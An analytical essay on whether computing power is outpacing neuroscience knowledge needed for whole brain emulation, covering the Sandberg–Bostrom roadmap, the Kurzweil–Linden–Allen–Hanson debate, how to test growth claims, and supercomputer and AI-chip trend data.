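# Comparing growth in computing power with growth in knowledge of the brain

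## What brain emulation needs from computers and from neuroscience

Whole brain emulation is the idea of running a brain as software. Scientists would scan a brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model, which would behave essentially as the original brain did. Nobody has done this for any animal, not even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a technical roadmap after a May 2007 workshop in Oxford, and researchers still use its definitions.

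Forecasts of when brain emulation will arrive often rest on the argument that computing power grows faster than knowledge of the brain's biology, chemistry and physics, so the computers will be ready before the neuroscience is. Checking that argument requires a fairly exact idea of what an emulation has to contain.

A brain is a network of neurons, cells that signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Ion channels, proteins in the cell's membrane, produce spikes by opening and closing to let charged atoms through. A neuron passes its signal to the next cell at a junction called a synapse, usually by releasing a chemical (a neurotransmitter) that makes that cell more or less likely to fire. Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons and synapses respond, often across many cells at once, and so affect mood, learning and perception. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons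 and, by the roadmap's round figure, 10<sup>15</sup> synapses.

### Emulation and simulation

A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior, at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom formalize this by letting x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs. The next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and the output is O(t) = g(x(t)), where f and g are the brain's rules. A model with its own rules F and G simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as f, allowing for a relabelling of the states.

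Requiring an emulation to match the original brain exactly is too strict. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference grows until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then behave in a way the original brain might have, but would not necessarily predict its actual behavior.

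*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it will most likely produce a plausible fabrication, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that produced it.

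So matching behaviour is weak evidence of emulation. This became a practical problem in March 2026, when the head of the company Eon Systems appeared to confirm that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Carboncopies Foundation replied in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) that the walking and grooming in the company's video were routines already programmed into the virtual body, and that the brain model only switched them on. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) then connected a worm's neural wiring to a simulated fly body through an artificial network, and trained that network until the fly walked, even though the system contained no copy of a fly's brain. One reviewer objected that worm circuits produce rhythms too, and that the trained network may have made real use of them. If so, the result would be less absurd than it looks, but it still would not be an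 emulation of a fly.

### Scanning, translating and running

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three capabilities.

Scanning starts with a dead brain, which technicians preserve chemically, cut into pieces and image piece by piece. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, so the images must resolve details of about 5 nanometres.

Translation turns the images into a model. Software traces each neuron through the images, finds its synapses, identifies its cell type and estimates the parameters for a model of that cell. This step also requires equations that describe how that type of cell behaves.

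Running the model, which the roadmap calls simulation, takes memory, processing speed and fast links between processors. It also takes a simple virtual body and surroundings, so that the brain has something to sense and act on.

Sandberg and Bostrom judged estimating those numbers from images to be the hardest and least understood part of this. Some synapses, for example, are "silent". They lack working receptors of a certain kind and do not respond until stimulation activates them. They look like any other synapse in an electron microscope, so even a perfect picture of the wiring would not show a modeller which connections work.

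That difficulty helps to explain why Zanichelli and colleagues group the capabilities differently, into recording the activity of living brains, mapping the wiring, and modelling. They put image tracing, formerly part of translation, under mapping, and the equations under modelling. Recording becomes a separate capability because dead tissue may not supply the firing rates and timing that modellers need to set a model's parameters, or a record of activity against which to check the finished model. They describe inferring function from structure alone as still unsolved, seventeen years after the roadmap listed it as an open question.

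The capabilities also have different sources of funding. Demand from games, commerce and science funds faster computers, whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain. Microscopy and neuron modelling depend mostly on research budgets, and a few tasks, such as inferring a synapse's properties from images at scale, have hardly any customers outside emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the aims of emulation. This gives some reason to expect the capabilities to grow at different rates, but it is not enough to estimate the difference.

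### Levels of detail

How much a model must contain depends on the finest parts it represents. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from coarse to fine, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the workshop. Each level from 5 to 10 adds something to the one before.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
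| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas as units, and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Populations of neurons, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual neurons, their spikes and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Adds concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each part of the cell |
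| 7 | Proteome | Adds concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Adds the way proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Adds where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Adds the position of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The computing that a model demands rises steeply down this list, while the understanding it demands tends to fall.

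At level 4, a typical model neuron is little more than a running total. Inputs raise or lower the total, and when it passes a threshold, the neuron fires and the total resets. Each synapse has a strength and perhaps a few more variables, since many synapses briefly weaken or strengthen after repeated use. A model of the fruit fly brain that a Berkeley group published in 2024 works roughly at this level, with about 140,000 such neurons connected as they are in a real fly.

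Level 5 models represent the neuron's shape by dividing its branches into short compartments, each small enough to have a single voltage. Modellers treat each compartment as an electrical circuit in which the membrane is a capacitor and the ion channels are variable resistors. Sandberg and Bostrom allow about 10,000 compartments for each neuron. Modellers include this detail because signals interact within the branches before they reach the cell body, so part of a neuron can work as a small network of its own. A model that keeps only a single running total may lose these interactions.

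Level 6 adds chemistry, tracking how much of each metabolite and neurotransmitter every compartment contains. The boundary with level 7 is not very firm in practice. About 200 chemical species, many of them proteins, take part in strengthening and weakening synapses, on which long-term memory depends. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a few variables per synapse would probably cover most of what experimenters observe, but they could not say whether an emulation would need the whole chemical cascade.

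An informal poll at the Oxford workshop put the level required for emulation at 4 to 6, though two participants were more hopeful about coarser models and two others thought elements of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is particular to one brain, and that capturing the full contribution of ion channels and cell chemistry probably required level 6 or finer. These were the opinions of a small group (the roadmap acknowledges thirteen participants by name), and later work has not measured the required level. Zanichelli and colleagues still list what biological detail is necessary as an unresolved question. The most detailed end of their scale includes neurons with compartments and several interacting neuromodulators, which is closer to levels 5 and 6 than to level 4.

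### Scale separation

Stopping at level 4, or at any level short of the last, assumes that the model can leave out all finer detail. This assumption is called scale separation. It holds when a system's behaviour above a certain scale depends on the details below that scale only through a few summary quantities. It holds for a laser, because physicists can predict how its patterns of light grow and fade without tracking the atoms that emit the light. It also holds for a computer, whose logic can be copied bit by bit without modelling the currents in its circuits. It fails for a turbulent fluid, where predicting the large eddies requires computing the small ones as well.

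In a brain, the break between scales might come at the synapse, where a simple rule for the synapse's strength could replace the chemistry. Or it might come lower, between individual molecules and their concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if there is no such break.

Houweling and Brecht found that stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so small disturbances can evidently grow into differences in behaviour. This counts against models that average over whole populations, but not against level 4, which represents every neuron. Synapses are also unreliable, and a model hardly needs to be more precise than the tissue. But even if small errors in a mechanism are tolerable, leaving the mechanism out may not be. The way to find out how much detail is needed is to model the same piece of nervous system at several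 levels and see at which of them the model stops matching the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues want this done first in the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly.

### Three kinds of knowledge

"Knowledge of the brain" can mean at least three things, which can grow at different rates. Brain data are measurements before anyone has explained them, such as images, recordings and gene sequences. Component knowledge covers the brain's parts and the local rules for how each one responds and changes. Whole-system understanding is knowing how the parts together produce perception, memory or a decision.

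Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulation mainly requires knowledge of the brain's components, applied to a very large amount of data. If a model contains a database of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next, running it should reproduce the behaviour of the whole. Suppose the brain binds separate features into one perception through rhythms shared by many neurons. If those rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model will produce them even if its builders do not know what they are for. Similarly, a Commodore 64 emulator reproduces the machine's instructions and timing, so it can run unmodified programs even if its author does not know how they work.

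The analogy makes the case for emulation look somewhat stronger than it is. Engineers designed the Commodore 64 so that its programs depend on the instructions and not on the electronics underneath, but nobody designed the brain with such a boundary. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation needs some functional understanding, because researchers have to recognise which data matter and test whether the model works. The reviewers of *The digital sphinx* object more strongly. One of them calls the choice of what to measure, and in how much detail, a deep unsolved problem, and cites the Blue Brain project, a large attempt at detailed brain modelling, as a lesson in what can go wrong. The objection shows that component knowledge includes knowing which components matter, which may take a long time to learn, though it does not show that anyone must explain thought before emulating a brain.

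The worm is the clearest case of an animal whose wiring is known but whose neurons are not understood well enough to emulate. Biologists published its wiring in 1986. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), a single computer chip of that decade could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has. Computers have therefore been powerful enough for a level 4 model of the worm for some forty years, but there is still no emulation of it. Schons, who led the 2025 report, attributes this to a lack of data for setting each neuron's parameters. A wiring map alone does not supply them. *Connectomes* (2026), a review of such maps, notes that they omit whether a connection excites or inhibits the next cell, and how strongly. Modellers infer whether it excites or inhibits from the neurotransmitter they think the cell uses, and estimate its strength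 by counting synapses.

Recordings help constrain a model of a neuron, but they do not fully determine it. Fitting experiments have shown that quite different combinations of ion channels can produce the same activity in a neuron, so a model can match a recording and still have the wrong combination.

For brain emulation, growth in computing power should be compared with growth in knowledge of the brain's components. Emulation does not require an explanation of consciousness, so the lack of one is not evidence that neuroscience is progressing too slowly for this purpose. The growing number of images that laboratories store is also a poor measure of progress, because it counts data rather than knowledge of components.

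### Linear and exponential growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount every year, and exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor every year. Doubling time is the usual way to describe exponential growth. If a quantity starts at N<sub>0</sub> and doubles every T years, after t years it equals N<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>t/T</sup>. Growing tenfold takes 3.32 doubling times, because 2<sup>3.32</sup> is about 10.

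If two archives each start with 100 items, and one gains 50 items a year while the other doubles every two years, both will contain 200 items after two years. After ten years the first will have 600 and the second 3,200, and after twenty years they will have 1,100 and 102,400. The second archive grows tenfold every 6.6 years as long as the pattern lasts. The first takes longer to double each time, with the first doubling taking two years, the next four, and the one after that eight.

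During the first two years, the archives never differ by more than nine items. Real counts contain errors, so two years of data would not be enough to tell which archive was growing exponentially.

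## How to state the claim so that it can be tested

The claim that computing power grows faster than knowledge of the brain became prominent in 2011, when several scientists criticised the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts. They accepted most of what he wrote about computers and rejected what he wrote about neuroscience. The exchange mixed several claims that need different evidence.

### Kurzweil and his critics

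Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, argued that brain science was growing exponentially, as computing was. By his figures, the resolution of brain scanners and the size of databases of scans and brain models were each doubling about once a year. He expected computing power to grow at least a millionfold in the next twenty years, which is about one doubling a year. He concluded that by the 2020s scientists would have the data and the computers to simulate a whole brain. Some colleagues told him that understanding the brain in detail would take a century or longer. He answered that they were assuming progress would continue at its current pace and ignoring its acceleration.

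This forecast depends on data turning into knowledge fairly quickly. Kurzweil thought data did so, because researchers had built working models of several brain regions soon after the necessary tools and data became available.

David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, disagreed in *The Singularity is Far* (July 2011). He accepted that computers, microscopes and gene sequencers were improving exponentially, and that brain data were accumulating exponentially too, but he thought understanding remained on a "stubbornly linear trajectory". His main example was the human genome. Sequencing had become much faster and cheaper, yet nobody could tell from the finished genome how a fertilised egg becomes a newborn. He also thought the Allen Brain Atlas, which shows where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain, was a wonderful tool that had led to few sudden insights. Most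 of the important discoveries, such as how chemical changes to DNA silence genes, had in his view come slowly and from small projects. He expected science to solve the brain's mysteries eventually, but not in time for uploading in the 2030s.

Linden had 28 years of experience in the field, and his distinction between data and insight is sound, but his examples do not establish that understanding grows linearly. He did not count insights per year, and slow exponential growth would also have felt like steady progress over a few decades of work.

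In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft and founder of a brain research institute, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a related argument, which they called the complexity brake, in *MIT Technology Review*. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that "the more we learn, the more we realize there is to know". They expected the brake to end eventually, because a brain has a finite number of neurons, but not in the foreseeable future. *Existential risk from AI* quotes further extracts, in which they describe progress as irregular, with long periods of laboratory work interrupted by unpredictable insights.

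Neuroscientists could learn more about the brain and still know a smaller share of what they need to know. Suppose they know 20 of the 100 facts they think they need. Ten years later they know 25, but their research has shown that they need 150. The share they know has fallen from 20% to about 17%.

Christof Koch, the chief scientist of Allen's institute, attached much larger numbers to the idea. In *Modular Biological Complexity*, Koch (2012) argued that completely understanding a living system would require probing a large fraction of the interactions among its parts. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* explains his calculation, which uses the Bell number, the number of ways to divide a set of things into groups. There are 5 ways to group three things and 115,975 ways to group ten. Working through the possibilities for the 2 million neurons that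 Koch assigned to the visual cortex would take something like 10 million years, even if tools improved as fast as computer chips.

That is a reason to doubt that anyone will understand the brain by testing every combination. It is a much weaker reason to doubt emulation, because a model has to include only the interactions that occur, and a wiring map rules out most of the others. Koch also suggested that if the brain consists of modules, as an electronic circuit does, researchers can study the interactions between modules instead of between all the parts, but nobody yet knew how to define the modules.

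Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book and had not answered its arguments. One of those arguments bears on the complexity brake. Kurzweil thought that whole brain regions often behave more simply than the neurons in them, so knowledge would not keep getting harder to acquire at larger scales. This simplicity may help someone who wants to copy what a region does, but it helps less with emulation at the level of spiking neurons or finer, where the model has to represent the neurons themselves.

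### Hanson's two questions

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Linden on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He was happy to defer to Linden on brain science, but asked how far it had advanced and how fast it was progressing. He also asked whether Linden was discussing the right kind of knowledge. Linden had written about the mysteries of consciousness, perception and decision, but Hanson thought emulation needed only good models of how each cell's outputs and internal state depend on its inputs.

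Hanson gave an example of the estimate he wanted. Suppose brain science is 20% of the way to its goal and advances by 5% of the total distance each decade. The remaining 80% would take 160 years, so counting from 2011, the work would end in 2171.

The same starting figures give a different date if growth is exponential. Going from 20% to 25% in a decade means multiplying by 1.25. To get from 20% to 100%, knowledge must grow fivefold, which takes log 5 / log 1.25 = 7.2 decades, so the work would end in about 2083.

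So assuming exponential instead of linear growth shortens the wait by almost 90 years. But with these figures, even exponential growth would miss Kurzweil's target, which Linden gave as 2039. To meet it, brain science would have needed to be 86% complete in 2011 if it was growing linearly, or about 54% if it was growing exponentially. Hanson's figures were only an illustration, but they show that Linden could have been right about the date and wrong about linear growth. The amount left to do mattered most, and Linden had not estimated it.

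AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) makes the same criticism of Allen and Greaves. Even if progress is slow and there is a long way to go, no one can show that science will miss a particular date without measuring both the speed and the distance.

In *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding*, Cannon (2011), a writer on technology and religion, sided with Hanson on the kind of knowledge required. Cannon accepted that understanding was growing linearly but denied that this mattered, since people can ride bicycles without knowing the physics of riding. Scanning a brain in enough detail and reproducing those details might be enough. But choosing which details to reproduce already takes component knowledge. Allen and Greaves had anticipated Cannon's argument. As AI Impacts summarises their article, even a good scan has to be completed with an understanding of how the parts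 behave, and they thought that scientists had little such understanding and were not gaining it exponentially.

### Three versions of the claim

"Computing power grows faster than knowledge of the brain" can mean at least three things:

- RATE: computing power has a shorter doubling time than knowledge of the brain.
- SHAPE: computing power grows exponentially, while knowledge grows only linearly.
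- ORDER: computing power becomes sufficient for emulation before knowledge does.

Linden argued for SHAPE. Allen and Greaves held a similar view but expected irregular jumps rather than a steady line. In Kurzweil's figures, brain data and computing both double about once a year, which contradicts RATE, at least for brain data. He still accepted something like ORDER. In 2005 he thought that supercomputers were almost powerful enough to emulate a human brain, but that the necessary scanning tools would not arrive until the 2020s.

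Forecasts of emulation depend on ORDER. RATE and SHAPE matter because people offer them as evidence for ORDER, but neither is enough to establish it. ORDER does not fully settle the forecast either, because it compares only computing and knowledge, and scanning could become sufficient later than both.

### Why a faster rate does not settle the order

If a quantity doubles every T years and still has to grow by a factor of G, it will be sufficient after T × log<sub>2</sub> G years, so the time depends on G as well as T. In all the invented cases below, computing power doubles every two years.

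| Growth in computing still needed | Computing ready in | Growth in knowledge still needed | Knowledge ready in | Ready first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 20 years | 8-fold, doubling every 10 years | 30 years | Computing |
| 1,000,000-fold | 40 years | 8-fold, doubling every 10 years | 30 years | Knowledge |
| 1,000,000-fold | 40 years | The last 10%, at 5% of the total per decade | 20 years | Knowledge |

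When knowledge doubles every ten years, RATE is true by a wide margin, since computing doubles five times as fast. Knowledge can still reach its required level first. If it has to grow eightfold, it does so when computing has to grow by a factor of more than 2<sup>15</sup>, or about 33,000. The last case shows that SHAPE does not guarantee ORDER either, because linear growth can finish first if it starts close to the required level.

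If computing and knowledge had to grow by the same factor, the faster-growing one would always be ready first. People who infer ORDER directly from RATE are in effect assuming this, but there is no particular reason to believe it.

Underestimating how much is still needed also causes a longer delay in whichever of the two grows more slowly. If emulation needs ten times as much computing as expected, and computing doubles every two years, the delay is 6.6 years. If it needs ten times as much knowledge, and knowledge doubles every ten years, the delay is 33 years. With linear growth, a tenfold increase in the amount still needed makes the whole wait ten times as long. This is a fairly good reason to worry more about knowledge than about computing, but it concerns only the uncertainty in the estimates and does not show which will arrive first.

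### Why the shape depends on the scale

Suppose neuroscientists have described 100 types of cell, and the number doubles every decade to 200, 400 and 800. On an ordinary graph, these counts curve upward, but their base-2 logarithms (6.6, 7.6, 8.6 and 9.6) lie on a straight line. Conversely, if an index of understanding rises by one point each decade, then 2 raised to the power of that index doubles each decade.

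The number of known cell types can be plotted directly, but "understanding" has no natural unit. *What drives the growth of black holes* (2025), a review that tries to measure progress in one area of astronomy, notes that a single conceptual revolution might count as more progress than a thousand small additions. If one scientist gave the revolution one point and another gave it a thousand, they would draw different curves from the same history.

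The ratio between two temperatures depends on the scale. 90 °F is twice 45 °F, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 32.2 and 7.2, a ratio of about 4.5. *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopedia article, concludes that statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale are of little use in science. "Understanding grows linearly" is such a statement until someone fixes a unit for understanding.

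Progress in computing can also look linear when it is measured by how well programs perform. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the computing power that programs used with their performance. In chess, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. From 1957 to 2019, chess programs' computing power grew by 38% a year, while their ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year. In weather forecasting, each tenfold increase improved three-day temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree. A critic who measures computing in operations per second and neuroscience in insights is therefore comparing an input with an outcome, and growth in both fields might be linear if both were measured by outcomes.

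The largest study to find linear growth in knowledge has a related weakness. In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) analysed the citations among 213 million publications. They measured knowledge with an index based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. They calculated the entropy of the citation network first without regard to its structure and then with it, and subtracted the second figure from the first to find how much uncertainty the structure removes. The number of publications grew exponentially, but from 1920 to 2020 the index rose almost in a straight line, and biology on its own showed the same pattern.

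But entropy is itself logarithmic. Picking out one of N equally likely papers takes log<sub>2</sub> N bits, so if the number of papers doubles every 15 years, the entropy rises by one bit every 15 years. An index made from the difference between two entropies could easily rise linearly just because the network was growing exponentially. The linear growth of this index therefore does not show that the number of things scientists know also grows linearly.

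In a check that did not use the index, Kang and colleagues also collected 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in the time from stating a conjecture to proving it. This is weak evidence for linear growth, because if the number of conjectures stated doubled each decade and each still took equally long to prove, the number of proofs would double too.

Another possibility is to count important discoveries. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher did this in 1978 and, according to a summary by the mathematician Cotton-Barratt, found that first-rate discoveries grew linearly while the resources for research grew exponentially. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* reports that data on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics fit the principle, except in the early phases of those disciplines. That exception could matter for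 neuroscience if parts of it are still young. The count also depends on who decides which discoveries are first-rate. If their standard rises as a field grows, the count will rise more slowly than knowledge does.

Growth can also be neither linear nor exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discusses the growth equation dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>, in which the rate of growth depends on the amount A already present. Growth is linear if r is 0 and exponential only if r is exactly 1, which is why economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case. If r is 1/2, A grows with the square of time, and each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. A better test is therefore whether the doubling time of knowledge is constant or getting longer. Computing needs the same test, because exponential growth need not continue. *Growth of global science* (2026) reports that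 the historian Derek de Solla Price observed exponential growth in science in the 1960s and expected it to run out of resources during the twenty-first century.

RATE also depends on the scale, though less severely. Kurzweil put the doubling time of scanner resolution per unit of volume at twelve months. Halving the width of the smallest visible cube fits eight times as many cubes into the same volume, which is three doublings. Resolution measured by width therefore doubles every three years.

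ORDER does not have this problem, because the curve reaches the amount of knowledge required for emulation in the same year whether the axis is linear or logarithmic. Testing ORDER does require defining how much knowledge is "sufficient", which is hard, but that difficulty is about emulation rather than how the graph is drawn.

### Findings that would support or refute each version

In a fair test, researchers choose the level of detail, the units and the period before looking at the results. A reasonable unit for component knowledge might be the number of cell types for which a model correctly predicts the responses of cells that the modellers have not yet seen.

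| Version | Findings that would support it | Findings that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| RATE | Over the same years, computing has a clearly shorter doubling time than component knowledge, and this holds in every reasonable unit | Component knowledge doubles as fast as computing, or faster |
| SHAPE | Over several doublings, the doubling time of knowledge lengthens as a straight line requires, while that of computing stays constant | The doubling time of knowledge stays constant or shortens, or that of computing lengthens as well |
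| ORDER | For a given brain and level of detail, researchers have enough computing power but cannot write a correct model because they do not know how the parts behave | Researchers can specify a correct model but no available computer can run it |

If computing power grows faster than knowledge of the brain under one reasonable choice of units but slower under another, RATE is undecided. If the doubling time of knowledge lengthens, but by less than linear growth requires, SHAPE is false as stated, even though knowledge still falls further and further behind an exponential.

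The best existing evidence for ORDER is that no one has emulated the roundworm *C. elegans*, even though computing power has been sufficient for decades. This shows that computing was not the last input to arrive. But some of the necessary measurements are also missing, so the last input may be measurements rather than knowledge.

Generalising from the worm to humans is also risky. A human brain has almost 300 million times as many neurons, and the computing power needed to model it grows at least in proportion. The knowledge needed probably grows much less, because many neurons are of the same type and follow the same rules. There could therefore be enough computing power to model a worm's brain before there is enough knowledge, while the order is reversed for a human brain.

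### Common mistakes

Comparisons often set a record on one side against ordinary practice on the other. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, had 480 specialised processors, and hardly anyone else who played computer chess owned anything similar. In neuroscience, one laboratory with a custom-built microscope can set a record that others take years to match. A comparison meant to predict the first brain emulation should probably use records on both sides, since the first team to succeed is likely to have exceptional equipment.

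People also confuse totals with unit costs. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol about twenty years after Deep Blue's victory, used some 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. Chips had become about 100 times better, and AlphaGo used roughly 75 times as many processors. The total doubled about every 1.6 years, while chip performance doubled only every 3 years. Someone who compares the total with the cost of scanning a cubic millimetre of brain is counting increased spending on computing as well as better technology.

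Unequal spending causes a similar error even when the units match. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) describes work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compared the rate of progress in several fields with the number of researchers in them. The regular doubling of transistors on a chip took a rising research effort. If computing advances faster than neuroscience because it has more money, the difference in speed is weak evidence about which is harder, and a large increase in funding for neuroscience could change the comparison. A forecaster who only wants to predict progress can use the raw rates, but has to assume that spending will keep growing as it has.

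The choice of start date can produce almost any doubling time. Suppose a new technique yields 5 results in its first year and the total rises by 5 each year thereafter. Between the first year and the eleventh, the total goes from 5 to 55, which looks like a doubling every 2.9 years. Over the next ten years it goes from 55 to 105, which is not quite one doubling. The growth is linear throughout, but a graph that starts when the technique is new makes it look very fast. Similarly, Kang and colleagues found that their index could rise rapidly for a while around major breakthroughs, even though its long-run growth was linear. Progress in neuroscience will therefore tend to look fast in a series that begins with the invention of a microscope, and slow in one that begins just after the early gains.

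## How to measure growth in computing power

Forecasters can measure computing power in at least five ways, which give very different growth rates. Computing power now increases tenfold in about two and a half years by the fastest-growing measure, but took almost nineteen years to do so by the slowest.

Some forecasters track price-performance, which is the computing speed that a dollar buys. Others track the speed of the fastest single machine or the total capacity of a large group of machines. Two other measures are memory per dollar and how quickly processors can fetch numbers from memory and pass them to one another.

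An emulation project has a limited budget and needs one tightly connected machine, because neurons all over the brain constantly exchange spikes. Price-performance multiplied by the budget gives the speed the project can afford, if someone can build and power a machine that large. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a serious project to be able to use one of the world's top 500 supercomputers, perhaps sharing the cost with other users. The speed of the fastest machine is therefore a reasonable guide to when a first emulation could run, while total computing capacity is a poor guide because it is spread over many sites that are busy with other work.

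Total computing power also rises when people spend more on it. Data on AI chips from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, separate the effect of spending from that of better performance per dollar. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Quarterly spending on the chips rose 16-fold after adjusting for inflation, from about $3.8 billion to $60 billion. The computing capacity sold per quarter therefore grew about 40-fold, mostly because of higher spending.

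Price-performance is the best of the five measures for a comparison with neuroscience because it comes closest to measuring the technology itself. Memory and data movement still need separate checks, since a machine with too little memory or slow data movement cannot run at its full speed.

### Growth rates before and after 2008

Most of the rates below come from two sources. The 2008 roadmap fitted exponential curves to decades of computer prices and speeds. The TOP500 list, which began in 1993, ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large set of linear equations. A petaflop/s is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and an exaflop/s is 10<sup>18</sup>.

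| Measure | Period | Years to grow tenfold | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer speed per dollar (roadmap) | To 2008 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Supercomputer speed (roadmap) | To 2008 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary computers' speed per dollar (roadmap) | To 2008 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Memory per dollar (roadmap) | To 2008 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Memory access speed (roadmap) | To 2008 | 18.9 | 5.7 |
| Fastest machine on the TOP500 | 2008–2026 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
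| 500th machine on the TOP500 | 2008–2026 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Total of the TOP500 | November 2025–November 2026 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| AI chips' speed per dollar | 2023–2025 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| AI computing capacity added each quarter | Estimate reported in 2026 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The TOP500 list does not record prices, so for the first row Sandberg and Bostrom treated growth in the machines' speed as growth in speed per dollar. That works only if the price of a top machine stayed the same, but it may have risen. They noted that the number of processors in each machine was also growing exponentially, and more processors usually cost more.

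Supercomputers have since improved more slowly than the roadmap assumed. In June 2008 the fastest was Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, with about 1 petaflop/s. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists the fastest machine of June 2026, LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 exaflop/s. The record therefore rose about 2,100-fold in eighteen years. At the roadmap's rate of tenfold every 3.9 years, it would have reached about 42 exaflop/s. The 500th-fastest machine fell further behind the roadmap's rate, reaching 2.66 petaflop/s instead of about 370.

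Sandberg and Bostrom warned that energy, cooling and space might limit the addition of processors. LineShine has 13.8 million processor cores and draws 42 megawatts, so the warning was reasonable. But the TOP500 list has also become less representative. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that only 27 new systems joined in November 2026, the fewest ever. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that the organisers think growth has shifted to large AI clusters, and cites an Epoch AI estimate that the AI capacity added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The combined speed of the listed machines grew by 31% in the year to November 2026, and LineShine alone supplied almost half of the increase.

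Price-performance, or computing speed per dollar, has grown more steadily over the long run. In an older study of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that now do most AI computing, Epoch AI found that it doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning. Its newer estimate of the doubling time for AI chips is 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3.

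A three-year series is short for measuring growth. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap had found similar unevenness over longer periods. In curves fitted to separate twenty-year stretches, the time for a tenfold gain clustered around 3.5, 4.4 and 8.7 years, and progress was slowest in the 1970s and 1980s. A doubling time of about two years is fair to use in a comparison, but the one year that Kurzweil assumed is too short for price-performance.

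The precision of the arithmetic also affects the measured speed. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, while AI programs often use 16 bits or fewer, which a chip can process much faster. El Capitan, the second-fastest machine on the list, reaches 1.8 exaflop/s on Linpack but 16.7 on a test that allows shorter numbers. A graph that begins with 64-bit speeds and ends with 16-bit speeds will show a jump even if the chips have not improved. Epoch AI avoids this in its newer series by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

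### What each level of detail demands

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the speed required for a human emulation by multiplying the number of items the model tracks by the number of operations needed to update each one and the number of updates per second. At the level of electrophysiology, for example, they assumed 10<sup>15</sup> compartments, 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, which makes 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s.

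| Level | FLOP/s in real time | Memory (terabytes) | Year when $1 million buys the speed: supercomputer trend | Ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Neuron populations | 10<sup>15</sup> | 50 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10<sup>18</sup> | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10<sup>25</sup> | 1,000,000 | 2044 | 2087 |
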